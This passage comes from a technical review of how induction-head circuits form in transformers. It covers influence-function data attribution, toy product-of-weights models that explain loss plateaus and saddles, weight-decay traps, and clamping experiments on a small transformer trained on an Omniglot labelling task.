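The circuit needs a reliability of about 0.20 if half of the tokens are repeats, about 0.37 if a tenth are, and about 0.89 if one in a hundred is. These figures apply to texts of 64 tokens and a fixed amount of training, so falling below the boundary does not prove that the circuit would never form.

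Reliability matters more than frequency. Models formed induction heads when the frequency was 0.1 and the reliability was 0.9, but not when the two values were swapped, although the total number of repeated pairs was the same. This makes sense because an induction head predicts the token that came next last time. A prediction that is usually right is useful even if the model can rarely make it, but one that is wrong nine times out of ten helps little, even if the model can make it often.

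Repetition was not always enough. When each token was drawn independently of the one before it, apart from the imposed repetition, no head reached a high prefix-matching score even with both quantities at 0.9, though other measures showed partial induction behaviour in some of these models. However, the two-layer transformer described earlier formed the circuit when trained on random tokens with one repeated stretch, so the circuit does not always require the previous token to be informative.

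### A sudden change without a sudden cause

Chen and colleagues tested whether the change is abrupt because the right data suddenly appeared in training. They used influence functions, which estimate what a model would have learned if one training text had counted slightly more. For each text, they compared the direction in which it moved a head's weights with the direction that would make the head copy better, after correcting for the curvature of the loss. They covered every text in the period when the head formed, about a million for the smallest model.

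The most influential tenth of the texts accounted for up to half of the total influence. Many of these texts were highly repetitive, such as XML files, LaTeX source, database records and gibberish that repeated the same few letters. Masking at most 10 per cent of the texts, chosen for their high influence, delayed or suppressed the formation of the induction head, while masking the same number at random made almost no difference. Models trained with additional influential texts eventually reached scores similar to those of models trained without the additions.

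The influential texts were spread evenly over time, however. Chen and colleagues divided the period into stretches of 100 updates and found about as many influential texts in each, although the head's score rose steeply in only part of the period. They also replaced the influential texts between updates 1,400 and 1,500, when the smallest model's head was forming, with influential texts from three other stretches. These replacements, which came from before and after the rise, all worked much better than random ones, so the data that arrived while the head was forming was not special.

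In a further test, the researchers masked a random 95 per cent of the texts during the formation period, so that each update used about 51 texts instead of 1,024. The head's score still rose appreciably. A random sample contains the same proportion of repetitive text as the whole, so the gradient points in roughly the same direction, with more noise. Removing the influential texts did damage, even though they were a much smaller share of the total, because it took away much of the gradient component that builds the circuit.

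The phase change is better thought of as the result of accumulated progress in the weights than of accumulated tokens. That progress depends heavily on the number of successive updates. Chen and colleagues describe a steady accumulation, with the phase change coming once the model has seen enough tokens, but their own masking experiment suggests that the number of tokens is not quite the right quantity. If it were, cutting the data by a factor of 20 should make the circuit take 20 times as many updates to form. By the formula of Aoyama and colleagues, a batch 20 times smaller needs only about three times as many.

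The effect of training data also depends on the state of the network. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 3 million parameters and gave tokens that continued a repeated pattern four times their normal weight in the loss. They applied this extra weight for a different period of 500 updates in each run, keeping the initial parameters, the data and its order the same. Early in training, the extra weight delayed the circuit or disrupted it altogether. Between updates 2,000 and 2,500, it had little effect on the course of learning. After update 4,000, it sharply increased the induction score.

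This fits with the even spread of influential texts. When Chen and colleagues moved texts from different times into the same short period, the texts were interchangeable. Lee and colleagues emphasised the same kind of token at different times, and the effect changed because the network had changed. Repetitive text was available throughout, but the network could use it well only after building enough of the circuit.

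A circuit's strength can appear to jump even when nothing abrupt causes it. Suppose the strength starts at 0.001 and grows by 1 per cent with every update. After 460 updates it has reached only about 0.1, and on a graph it still looks almost flat. About 230 updates later it reaches 1. The percentage growth rate never changed, but nine tenths of the increase came in the last third of the updates. A circuit would grow this way if each part improved faster the stronger the other part was.

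## Why gradient descent can build parts that multiply each other

The simplest model of two parts that need each other has only two weights. Let a be the strength of the previous-token head and b the strength of the matching step in the induction head. The circuit contributes their product, which should be 1, and the loss is

L = ½(1 − ab)²

Real heads have thousands of weights, but the induction head's attention score has the same structure, since it is zero if either head's weights are zero. In the model, finishing one part without the other does not reduce the loss, which is 0.5 when a = 1 and b = 0, the same as when both weights are zero.

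### Why two parts escape from zero

The slope of the loss is −b(1 − ab) for a and −a(1 − ab) for b. If both weights are exactly zero, both slopes are zero, so the naive argument against induction circuits is correct at this single point. But at a = 0.01 and b = 0.02, the slopes are about −0.02 and −0.01, so both weights grow. This works even if one part is missing at first. At a = 0 and b = 0.01, the slope for a is −0.01, so a starts to grow, and b grows too once a is above zero.

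When two parts multiply each other, each part's gradient is proportional to the strength of the other, so as one grows, the other learns faster. In *Position*, Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) call this mutual amplification between layers the dynamical feedback principle, and argue that it explains several kinds of sudden change in the training of real networks.

The calculation is easiest under gradient flow, the limit of very small steps, in which each weight changes continuously at a rate equal to its downhill slope. While ab is tiny, the factor 1 − ab is practically 1, so a grows at the rate b and b grows at the rate a. Adding and subtracting the two rates gives

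rate of (a + b) = a + b

rate of (a − b) = −(a − b)

The sum grows by a factor of e (about 2.72) in each unit of time, and the difference shrinks by the same factor. Suppose training starts at a = 0.02 and b = −0.01. The product has the wrong sign, so at first both weights move towards zero. Their sum is 0.01 and growing, and their difference is 0.03 and shrinking. After 0.55 units of time b passes through zero, and from then on both weights grow. If the sum is negative at the start, both weights end up negative, which is just as good because their product is still 1. Training fails only if a + b is exactly zero, which has probability zero for a random start.

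This makes zero a saddle point. The loss is about ½ − ε² when both weights equal a small number ε, and about ½ + ε² when they are ε and −ε. A loss barrier is different because there is a local minimum behind it, where the loss rises in every direction. Gradient flow never increases the loss, so it cannot leave that minimum.

*A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (Chen, Jiang and Wang, 2025) calls a saddle strict if the loss curves downwards in at least one direction, as it does here. It cites proofs that gradient methods almost always escape strict saddles from a random start. Escape can still be slow, and the time it takes depends heavily on the number of parts.

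### From two parts to three

If two equal parts both have strength x, each grows at the rate x(1 − x²). Going from 0.01 to 0.5 then takes

½ ln[(0.25 × 0.9999) / (0.0001 × 0.75)] ≈ 4.1 units of time

With a learning rate of 0.01, one unit is 100 steps, so this is about 410 steps. A single part with the loss ½(1 − a)² would take only 0.7 units, and it would improve fastest at the start.

With three parts, the loss is ½(1 − abc)², and the slope for each part is proportional to the product of the other two. If all three parts equal x, each grows at the rate x²(1 − x³). While x is small, this rate is close to x², so growing from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about 1/0.01 − 1/0.5 = 98 units of time, or 9,800 steps at the same learning rate.

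The same reasoning gives a general law for k equal parts. Each part's slope is the product of the k − 1 others, so early in training

x′ = x^(k−1)

where x′ is the rate of growth. As a proportion of x, that rate is x^(k−2). For two parts it is constant, which is ordinary exponential growth. For three parts it equals x itself, so a part with a strength of 0.01 grows by only 1 per cent per unit of time. The first doubling, from 0.01 to 0.02, takes 50 of the 98 units, the next takes 25 and the one after that 12.5.

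| Strength of each part | Two parts: time | Two parts: loss | Three parts: time | Three parts: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.490 | 90 | 0.499 |
| 0.5 | 4.1 | 0.281 | 98 | 0.383 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 0.018 | 99.5 | 0.037 |

Three parts take 90 units of time to grow tenfold, and the loss falls by only 0.001 during that time. Over the next 9.5 units, the loss falls almost to zero. A graph of the loss shows a long plateau followed by a sudden drop.

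The starting strength also matters far more with three parts than with two. Halving it adds 0.7 units to the time for two parts but roughly doubles the time for three, because with three parts the time is close to 1 divided by the starting strength.

The reason is that the saddle is much flatter. With three equal parts of strength ε, the loss is about ½ − ε³, so at ε = 0.01 it is one millionth below its value at zero, compared with one ten-thousandth for two parts. Singh and colleagues prove that zero is still a saddle. The usual test fails because all the second derivatives there are zero, so they show directly that the loss falls in one direction and rises in another. This saddle is non-strict in the terminology of Chen, Jiang and Wang, so the general theorems about escaping saddles no longer cover it.

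Wrong signs also make training take longer. If the three parts start at strengths of 0.03, 0.02 and −0.01, they shrink for about 19 units of time, until the weakest passes through zero, and then start to grow. Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, shows a run with seven weights that all start near 1 and whose product must reach −1. The weights shrink together, hardly move for a long time, and converge once one of them has turned negative. The number of steps needed to converge can grow exponentially with the number of weights.

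### Networks that obey the product law

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) derived the product law before transformers existed, in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. They studied deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by one weight matrix after another. Such a network can compute only what a single matrix could, but it learns differently because its matrices multiply each other.

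For suitable starting weights, Saxe and colleagues could split the learning of a network with two weight matrices into separate modes. Each mode links one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs, and it has a strength s, which measures how strongly the two go together in the data. If a and b are the network's weights into and out of the hidden layer for that mode, then a grows at the rate b(s − ab) and b at the rate a(s − ab). With s = 1 this is the model above. The product follows an S-shaped curve, and from a small starting value ε the time to learn the mode is roughly

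t ≈ (1/s) ln(s/ε)

A relationship that is twice as strong therefore takes about half as long to learn. The curves also fitted networks with small random starting weights reasonably well, as well as a network with a nonlinear hidden layer on the same task. Saxe and colleagues warn that the nonlinear result probably depends on the task.

Language models fit this prediction only in part. If repetition in the text plays the role of s, more repetition should make the induction circuit form sooner. Aoyama and colleagues found that more repetition made the prefix-matching score rise more steeply but did not significantly change when the rise began.

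Saxe and colleagues also found that having many factors does not have to make learning slow. They trained linear networks with up to 100 layers to recognise handwritten digits, using specially aligned starting weights and the best learning rate for each depth, and the learning time levelled off as depth increased. The product of the factors started at 0.001 in every network. With 99 weight matrices, that means each factor started at about 0.93, already close to its final value. With ordinary random starting weights, learning time kept growing with depth. Learning is slow when the starting product is tiny, as it will be when the parts have to grow from very small values.

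Attention layers also contain such products. *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studies a layer without softmax that sees pairs of inputs and outputs from an unknown linear rule and has to predict the output for a new input. Theorists often merge a head's query and key weights into one matrix. The head's output is then a product of the value weight and the merged matrix, and the loss shows one plateau and one abrupt drop. The length of the plateau grows with the logarithm of 1 divided by the starting size of the weights, as the law for two parts predicts.

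Real transformers keep queries and keys separate, which makes a product of three parts. In that version, the loss fell in several drops separated by plateaus, with one drop for each main direction of variation in the inputs. Zhang and colleagues saw the same difference between one drop and several when they put softmax back.

*Focus and Dilution* (2026), a related analysis of attention, finds that the query and key weights stay close to their small starting size throughout the first stage of training, while other weights grow. The first-order term in the equations for the query and key weights is zero at the origin, as it is for each of three multiplied parts.

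Plateaus can also occur away from zero. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) prove that any point where a smaller network would stop learning reappears in a larger network as a point with zero gradient. Under mild conditions, this point is a saddle unless the smaller network already solves the task. A model can therefore learn everything that one attention head can do, pause near a saddle, and then start using a second head. That fits the plateau at 0.69 nats in the labelling task, where the network copies labels but does not yet match them. Zhang et al. also point out that other starting weights can remove the plateaus, so a product of parts does not guarantee a plateau.

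### Vectors instead of single numbers

A part of a real network is a direction in a space of many dimensions, and most of what its random starting weights contain is irrelevant. The toy model of Singh and colleagues builds on one by Jermyn and Shlegeris (2022), who studied this case. In their first task, the target is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the product aᵢbⱼ, so two vectors, a and b, determine the whole matrix. It therefore has rank one. Two learned vectors, p and q, have to reproduce it, and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors. Under gradient flow,

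p′ = a(b · q) − p|q|²

and the equation for q has the same form. The second term shrinks p in every direction. The first term makes p grow along the correct vector a, but only in proportion to how far q already points along b.

In 100 dimensions, random vectors are nearly perpendicular to their targets, so the first term starts very small. The loss first falls while the irrelevant content fades. It then stays flat while the correct components grow from almost nothing, drops suddenly once they dominate, and levels off. The model with single numbers doesn't show the early fall because it has no irrelevant directions.

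Jermyn and Shlegeris then raised the rank of the target, which is the number of vector pairs needed to build it. At rank 100, the maximum, the plateau vanished, and the early fall led straight into a slow, steady decline. A hundred random vectors in a hundred dimensions together span the space, so each target vector overlaps noticeably with some of the learned ones from the start. The pattern is less clear at intermediate ranks. Jermyn and Shlegeris argue that plateaus shorten as the rank rises, but in their example the plateau was more drawn out at rank 10 than at rank one. Each attention head uses only a small part of the residual stream and so has low rank, which makes the cases with plateaus more relevant.

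Jermyn and Shlegeris's last example imitates a whole attention head. It has four matrices, like the query, key, value and output weights. Two are multiplied to give one half of the head, the other two are multiplied to give the other half, and the target is a combination of both halves. The example leaves out softmax, and they call the loss artificial.

The useful term in each matrix's gradient contains the overlap between the other half of the head and its target. If this overlap is negative, the gradient pushes the matrix the wrong way, much as wrong signs did in the simpler model. But flipping the signs of two matrices leaves the head unchanged, so there are many correct solutions, and one is probably near any starting point. In a simulation at rank 2, the loss stayed flat and then dropped suddenly. Jermyn and Shlegeris conclude that the plateau lasts longer with more components, because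 more of them must be in place before any gets a strong gradient.

Singh and colleagues extended the two vectors to three, because they wanted to compare the result with an induction circuit. Trained together, the three vectors produced a plateau and a sudden drop. When one of them was fixed at its final value from the start, learning was faster but still abrupt. With two fixed, the plateau disappeared and the loss fell smoothly. The single-number model shows how large these effects can be. From 0.01 to 0.5, three growing parts take 98 units of time, two take 4.1 and one takes 0.7. (Singh and colleagues applied the same method, which they call clamping, to real networks.)

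Singh and colleagues tracked how closely one vector in the three-vector model pointed along its target while all three were learned together, and this measure jumped abruptly too. That vector is easy to learn by itself, but during normal training the other two delay its progress. An abrupt rise in one part's score therefore does not mean that this part was the hard one to learn.

### Do the usual loss and optimiser change the result?

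Readers of Jermyn and Shlegeris's work objected that language models are trained with cross-entropy instead of squared error, and with the Adam optimiser instead of plain gradient descent.

The first objection matters little near zero. Suppose there are two possible labels, and the correct one's score exceeds the other's by the product ab. The cross-entropy loss is then ln(1 + e^(−ab)), which is 0.69 nats at zero. The slopes near zero have the same form as before but half the size, so the parts take roughly twice as long to grow from 0.01 to 0.5, or 8 units of time for two parts and 196 for three. Only the end of training differs, because the loss never quite reaches zero and the weights keep growing slowly. When readers repeated the vector simulations with cross-entropy, the loss had two plateaus at rank 2 and still none at full rank. At rank 10, they had trouble getting the loss down to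 zero.

Adam is a more serious complication. It divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so a weight with a tiny but consistent gradient moves about as fast as one with a large gradient. If the gradients contained no noise, every part would grow by roughly the learning rate at each step. At a learning rate of 0.001, growing from 0.01 to 0.5 would take about 490 steps with either two or three parts. Plain gradient descent would take about 4,100 steps with two parts and 98,000 with three. The loss curve would still begin flat under Adam, because three parts at a strength of 0.25 have a product of only 0.016, but smaller starting weights would no longer lengthen the plateau much.

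Noise in real gradients limits this advantage. When the noise is much larger than the useful signal, Adam divides the gradient by the size of the noise, which does not shrink along with the signal. The average step is therefore proportional to the signal again, and the product law applies again with a different time scale. A language model early in training is probably somewhere between the noise-free case and this one.

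The simulations loosely fit that picture. Jermyn agreed that the theoretical argument doesn't hold for Adam, but found that most of the behaviour stayed the same, except that a plateau reappeared at full rank. Another reader found that a variant of Adam just sped up learning at rank one. These tests were informal and had few runs, and a participant in the discussion warned against reading much into any single run.

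The choice of optimiser can also change the order of learning. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses linear attention under an idealised form of Muon, an optimiser that gives the different directions in a weight matrix's update equal size. The model then learns all the heads at the same time, instead of one after another as under gradient flow, so the staged pattern is partly a property of plain gradient descent.

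### When a cost turns the saddle into a trap

Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, is one possible cause of a loss barrier. In the discussion of the vector model, Jermyn expected it only to speed up the early shrinkage and to leave the final weights slightly too small. For two parts that is nearly right, but with three parts a penalty can stop learning completely. The calculation that follows is a worked illustration, not a published result. It adds a cost of λ times the sum of the squared weights, where λ sets how heavy the penalty is:

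L = ½(1 − ab)² + λ(a² + b²)

Near zero, the sum a + b now grows at the rate (1 − 2λ)(a + b). If λ is below ½, zero is still a saddle, and gradient descent moves away from it from almost every starting point. With λ = 0.1, the sum grows a fifth more slowly and the product ends at 0.8 instead of 1. If λ is ½ or more, zero is the best solution, so gradient descent should stay there.

In this example, with λ = 0.02, finishing one part alone raises the loss by 0.02, while finishing both lowers it by 0.46. Growing both parts together lowers the loss from the first step, so gradient descent meets no barrier, even though the losses of the finished parts would put them in the "barrier" row of the earlier table. Measuring how each finished part alone changes the loss is therefore not enough to tell whether gradient descent can build the pair.

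With three parts the loss is

L = ½(1 − abc)² + λ(a² + b² + c²)

Close to zero, the benefit of the circuit is about abc, a product of three small numbers, while the cost involves products of only two. The cost is always larger if the weights are small enough. Zero is therefore a local minimum for any λ above 0, however light the penalty. Equal parts grow at the rate

x′ = x[x(1 − x³) − 2λ]

which is positive only if x is above roughly 2λ (for small λ). Take λ = 0.01, so that the threshold is about 0.02. Parts that start at 0.03 grow until each is about 0.99 and the loss is 0.03. Parts that start at 0.01 shrink to nothing, and the loss stays at 0.5.

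At the threshold between the two outcomes, the loss is only about 0.000004 higher than at zero. Random error in the steps might carry the weights across such a low barrier, but gradient flow cannot cross it.

Published results confirm the same difference between two parts and three for networks of any width. Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022), in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network*, proved that in a linear network with weight decay, zero is either a saddle or the best solution when there are two layers of weights, and always a local minimum when there are three or more. Chen, Jiang and Wang classified all the points with zero gradient in such problems. If a target pattern is strong enough, the matching part of the network has two possible non-zero sizes, and the smaller one is a strict saddle, like the threshold at 0.02.

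Ordinary starting weights can lie on the wrong side of such a threshold. Ziyin and colleagues estimate that this happens when the relationship in the data is weak compared with the penalty. They trained nonlinear networks with three layers of weights on tasks of varying difficulty. When the relationship was weak enough, the networks stayed at the useless zero solution, even though a simple linear model learned the same tasks. These results don't show that a real induction circuit would get stuck in this way, because weight decay in language models is usually light and their heads start with random weights that are small but far from zero.

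The trap also depends on all three parts having to grow at once. In the labelling task, gradient descent can build the copying step first. Setting c = 1 in the three-part model leaves a and b with the two-part loss plus a constant, so zero is again a saddle for any λ below ½. At λ = 0.01, a and b can then grow from 0.01 to 0.5 in about 4 units of time, although 0.01 was too small a start when all three parts had to grow together.

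## Which pieces must be learned together: experiments that hold parts fixed

If the parts of an induction circuit multiply each other, giving a network some of them ready-made should shorten the plateau, and leaving only one to learn should remove it. Singh and colleagues tested this on a small transformer trained on their labelling task. They also wanted to know whether gradient descent learns any of the circuit's five computations together as a single part, and if so, which ones.

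### The task and the network

The images in the task come from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. Most experiments use 50 characters, with one image of each, and five labels. In a sequence such as "A 0 B 1 A", the letters stand for images and the digits for labels, and the correct answer is 0.

The 50 characters form 1,225 pairs. The five labels form ten pairs, and the researchers kept two for testing and used the other eight for training. Each combination of a character pair and a label pair allows eight arrangements, depending on which character comes first, which label it receives and which character returns at the end. That makes 1,225 × 8 × 8 = 78,400 training sequences.

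The transformer has two layers of eight heads, no MLPs and 64 numbers per position. A separate, fixed vision network turns each image into a vector. Training on a million sequences took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop, so the researchers could easily retrain the transformer many times with different parts fixed.

After the loss plateaus at ln 2, or 0.69 nats, accuracy rises from 50 to 99.99 per cent. The network also does well on 100 characters absent from training and on held-out label pairs, so it has learned a general procedure and not just memorised the sequences.

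### Why hold parts fixed during training?

Clamping means holding chosen activations at the values they would have after training, while the rest of the network learns as usual. Activations are the numbers a network computes from a particular input, as opposed to its weights. The idea comes from optogenetics, a neuroscience method for controlling the activity of chosen nerve cells.

By clamping the induction head's attention to a perfect pattern from the first update, a researcher can measure how fast copying develops when attention is good. A researcher can also substitute the perfect pattern in each saved checkpoint and measure the loss that remains. That test can't show how fast copying would have developed with good attention, because the copying weights in each checkpoint developed while the attention was still poor.

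Singh and colleagues ran both tests. When they supplied perfect attention to the checkpoints, the loss stayed on a plateau across checkpoints and then dropped suddenly, as if copying itself consisted of several interacting parts. When they clamped the attention during training, the loss fell smoothly from the start. Copying had seemed abrupt in the checkpoints only because the other parts were delaying it.

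A simpler way to supply a finished part is to transplant its weights from a trained network. The researchers tried this with the first layer, and the second layer learned much faster when the donor network had started from the same random weights as the recipient. Networks with different starting weights write their marks into different directions of the residual stream, and a new second layer has to learn which directions to read. The random starting weights therefore influence where the two layers later connect, which fits the idea that they contain faint traces of a circuit. The main experiments avoid this complication by clamping activations.

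### Six training runs compared

The main comparison uses a network with only one active second-layer head, Head 3. This is the simplest version that still shows the abrupt drop.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | What the loss does |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Almost the same |
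| The whole first-layer step | Matching and copying | Much sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| The first-layer step and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential fall |
| Copying | The first-layer step and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| The first-layer step and copying | Matching | Close to an exponential fall |

The paper counts "iterations" here, but elsewhere it measures training in sequences, with 32 sequences per update. If these iterations are also sequences, the normal drop takes about 6,000 updates.

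The researchers supplied attention to the previous token by forcing one first-layer head to attend only to that token. This made little difference, even when they forced several heads. Forcing all eight slowed learning severely, probably because some of these heads normally help with copying.

Supplying the whole first-layer step takes two passes through the network. For the sequence "A 0 B 1 A", the second layer first receives "A A 0 B A", in which each middle position holds the token before it. The second layer computes its attention from this shifted sequence, then applies it to the original sequence to collect the labels. This is easier than the real task because a token and its label never have to share one vector. The loss still dropped abruptly, so matching and copying must depend on each other.

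For matching, the clamp puts all of Head 3's attention on the correct label. For copying, the clamp uses the head's attention scores for the two labels directly as their output scores and rules out the other three labels, so the network only has to learn where to attend.

The table supports a division into three subcircuits. Copying is one piece, because the loss falls smoothly when copying is all that is left to learn. By the same test, matching is also one piece, though the result is somewhat less clear. The first-layer step must contain at least one more piece, because the plateau returns when that step and matching have to develop together. Similarly, in the three-vector model, the plateau disappeared only after two of the vectors were fixed.

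The evidence is weakest for the first layer. None of the reported runs trains only that layer, so the case for treating it as a single piece relies on elimination. Muşat and colleagues also judged the shapes of the curves by eye, and they describe the matching curve only as "more exponential". However, they also arrived at three quantities by a different method, which the next section explains.

Before these experiments, researchers had mostly studied the previous-token head and the matching step, and often assumed that copying was easy. Copying lowers the loss by itself and also affects how fast matching can develop. If the two labels have nearly the same effect on the output, attending to the right one barely changes the prediction, so the slope for matching is small.

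### A partly built match

Normal training never starts with a perfect part, so another experiment tested whether a poor version also helps. The researchers fixed one second-layer head at different levels of accuracy and left the other heads free to learn. They measured accuracy as the attention to the correct label minus the attention to the wrong one, so 70 per cent on the correct label and 30 per cent on the wrong one gives 0.4.

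At 1, the loss fell exponentially. At lower values above 0, it still fell exponentially, but more slowly. At 0, the usual plateau and sudden drop returned as the network built the circuit from its other heads. Even a partly accurate match therefore lets the network start learning to copy immediately, without first having to reach some threshold of usefulness.

The loss also fell exponentially when the head attended only to the wrong label. The network copied both labels from the sequence and then subtracted the wrong one. This "anti-induction" solution works but rarely appears in normal training. Singh and colleagues suggest this is because imperfect versions of it work less reliably across different pairs of labels, so gradient descent has no good path to it.

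### Characters slow matching, labels slow copying

Adding either characters or labels to the task delays the sudden drop. Clamping shows that the two delays have different causes, which is easy to miss when looking only at the whole network.

| Change to the data | Matching learned alone | Copying learned alone | Whole circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| More characters | Slower | About as fast | Later |
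| More labels | About as fast | Slower | Later |

This makes sense, because a network that sees more characters has to tell more of them apart when matching, and one that sees more labels has to copy them more precisely. It is also good evidence that the division between matching and copying is real, since with an arbitrary division, each change in the data would probably have slowed both pieces. The difference doesn't show when only the first layer is supplied, because both changes then slow the learning of the rest of the circuit.

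The pattern held for most of the five sets of starting weights tested, although networks sometimes learned 15 labels as quickly as ten. The researchers suggest that a larger vocabulary could delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder, but they did not test this.

### Many heads can do the same job

In the full network, all eight second-layer heads behave like induction heads to some extent. Head 3 is the strongest and the first to form. The finished network is right about 98 per cent of the time with only head 3 active, and also with only the other seven active. Removing any one of those seven has almost no effect.

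Removing one head at a time can make useful heads look useless, because other heads compensate for the loss. Singh and colleagues therefore also switch off all but one head and measure what that head can do alone. Olsson and colleagues' ablations in language models remove a single head at a time, so they may understate what each head contributes.

The network can learn without the spare heads. The researchers trained it eight times from the same starting weights, with a different second-layer head as the only active one each time. Every version reached nearly perfect accuracy, only somewhat later than the full network. Head 3 was also the fastest alone, which may be why it becomes the strongest when all the heads train together. But the order of the others changes. Head 1 is the second to form in the full network but the third slowest alone, so an existing induction head seems to affect which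 head forms next.

Later heads may specialise in correcting the mistakes of earlier ones, but the evidence is mixed. Head 3 copies two of the five labels slightly less reliably than the rest, and two heads that form later copy those labels almost perfectly. But the sequences that Head 3 gets wrong also tend to be harder for the other heads.

The first layer contains three previous-token heads, and the connections between the layers are many to many:

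| Previous-token head in the first layer | Induction heads in the second layer that it can serve |
|---|---|
| Head 1 | Head 3 |
| Head 2 | Heads 1, 2 and 3 |
| Head 5 | Heads 1 and 3 |

The best single pair, Head 2 in the first layer and Head 3 in the second, reaches 90 per cent accuracy when the second layer's values stay intact. Removing the other five first-layer heads' contribution to the values that the second layer copies reduces accuracy to 34 per cent. Even in this small network, the circuit is therefore a group of overlapping paths rather than one pair of heads.

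Language models also have spare induction heads, though a smaller share of all heads takes part. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) finds between 3 and 11 heads in the induction circuits of five models, the smallest with 124 million weights. Pythia 1B, for example, uses 3 of its 128 heads. The heads that make up the circuit can also change during training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports that the two strongest induction heads in OLMoE at first put about 160 times as much attention on the relevant token as they would if they spread attention evenly. By the end of training, one head had fallen to three times the even level and the other to the even level, but other heads still formed an induction circuit.

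### Why spare heads make a lucky start more likely

Two layers of eight heads each contain 64 possible cross-layer pairs, and gradient descent needs only one pair to start reasonably well. In the two-weight model from the previous section, half of all random starts give the product the wrong sign, which slows training. But if the heads form eight separate pairs, the chance that all eight start with the wrong sign is 1 in 256.

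Spare pairs help in two further ways, which the same simple model illustrates. First, their contributions add up. A single pair of weights that both start at 0.01 takes 4.1 units of time to reduce the loss from 0.5 to 0.28, while eight such pairs take about 3.0. Second, a larger network is more likely to contain a pair with unusually large starting weights. This second effect matters most when three parts must grow together. A single set of three weights starting at 0.01 takes 98 units to reach the same loss, and adding up hardly helps, since eight such sets take 96. A single set starting at 0.02 takes only 48.

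The starting weights can also decide which of several possible circuits forms. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) study a simplified transformer with more than one possible solution. They find sharp boundaries between the starting weights that lead to one circuit and those that lead to another.

But training does not depend on one lucky pair of heads. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) identified three previous-token heads in a network that had learned a similar labelling task. In checkpoints from around the time when in-context learning was strongest, switching these heads off reduced in-context learning to chance. They then retrained the network from the same starting weights with those three heads off from the beginning.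 In-context learning still emerged, only slightly later, because other heads took over. This may also help explain why Aoyama and colleagues found no effect of model size on when induction heads form, since even their smallest language models may have had plenty of usable pairs.

### Does the result carry over to other tasks?

The three subcircuits appeared with all five sets of starting weights, and the order of the training data made almost no difference. But the 2024 experiments use a tiny network and sequences of only five tokens, with the images and labels always in the same places. A network trained on ordinary text learns many other things while the circuit is forming. In principle, researchers could clamp parts of a large language model too. Singh (2025), in *Learning dynamics of emergent in-context learning in transformers*, estimates that each training step with clamping takes about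 three times as much compute as measuring a saved checkpoint, though clamped networks may need far fewer steps.

Later work on other tasks supports the idea that learning where to attend is important. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained small transformers on algorithmic tasks and found that slow learning of the attention pattern was a main cause of the plateau. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), a network has to pick out a few relevant inputs and then do easy arithmetic. On a large version of this task, the network made no progress in 10,000 steps, but it learned immediately when given a bias towards the correct attention pattern. Unlike the labelling task, these tasks leave little to learn once the attention is right.

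Some of the 2024 findings depend on the set-up. In the follow-up, the heads' contributions no longer simply add up. Sharpening one head's attention improves that head's performance alone but often makes the full network worse. The position encoding also matters more. The 2024 network uses rotary encoding, and supplying attention to the previous token hardly helps it. In the follow-up, two-layer networks with rotary encoding did not develop in-context learning at all, and the researchers had to give each position its own learned vector. They suspect that previous-token heads are too hard to learn without these vectors, so forming these heads may be a serious obstacle in some networks.

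The follow-up also shows how another strategy can supply part of the circuit. The researchers used 12,800 characters and assigned labels at random in every sequence, so that only in-context learning could solve the task, and the network got stuck on a long plateau. When each character instead kept the same label throughout training, in-context learning emerged quickly, although the network could also memorise the labels. Later in training, the network switched to a mixed strategy, in which it recalled a character's usual label, looked for that label in the sequence and copied it.

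The two strategies use nearly the same second layer. When Singh and colleagues took the finished second-layer and output weights from this network and held them fixed in a new one, the new network quickly learned the version with random labels. The first network had used in-context learning earlier, and its second layer might have been left over from that stage, so they repeated the test with weights from a network whose training data allowed only the mixed strategy. These also worked, but only if taken from the middle of training, between about 10 and 32 million sequences. Earlier weights were not developed enough, and later ones were probably too specialised. So for part of training, gradient descent was building most of an induction circuit's second layer because it was useful for the mixed strategy.

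## Where the first useful signal comes from, and in what order the parts form

In the model with three multiplied weights, every slope is zero when all three weights are zero, so learning has to start from the small nonzero values that random initialization gives them. Attention layers have another source of signal. The attention weights from a softmax always sum to one, so a head whose query and key weights are all zero still attends evenly to every position it can see. It passes on the average, which contains a little of the right information. Muşat and colleagues show that, in a simplified transformer, this faint signal is enough for training to build an induction circuit from weights that all start at zero.

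### What an untrained head passes on

In the labelling task, the correct answer for the sequence "A 0 B 1 B" is 1. If no position attends to itself, an untrained first layer gives position 2 a copy of A, position 3 equal parts of A and 0, and position 4 equal parts of A, 0 and B. Of these positions, only position 4, which holds the correct label, receives any B. A second-layer head that compares the final B with what the first layer collected at each position will therefore score the correct label slightly higher than the rest, even before the first layer has learned anything.

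The untrained second layer also passes on some information. It gives the final position an equally weighted average of A, 0, B and 1, a quarter of which is the correct label. With N pairs in the sequence, the correct label makes up 1/(2N) of this average, and the trace of the queried item at its label has a strength of 1/(2N − 1).

The leak depends on softmax. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares softmax attention with linear attention, which uses the raw scores as weights. With very little training data, softmax attention still averages its inputs evenly, while linear attention contributes nothing because its scores are near zero.

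### From 28,672 weights to three

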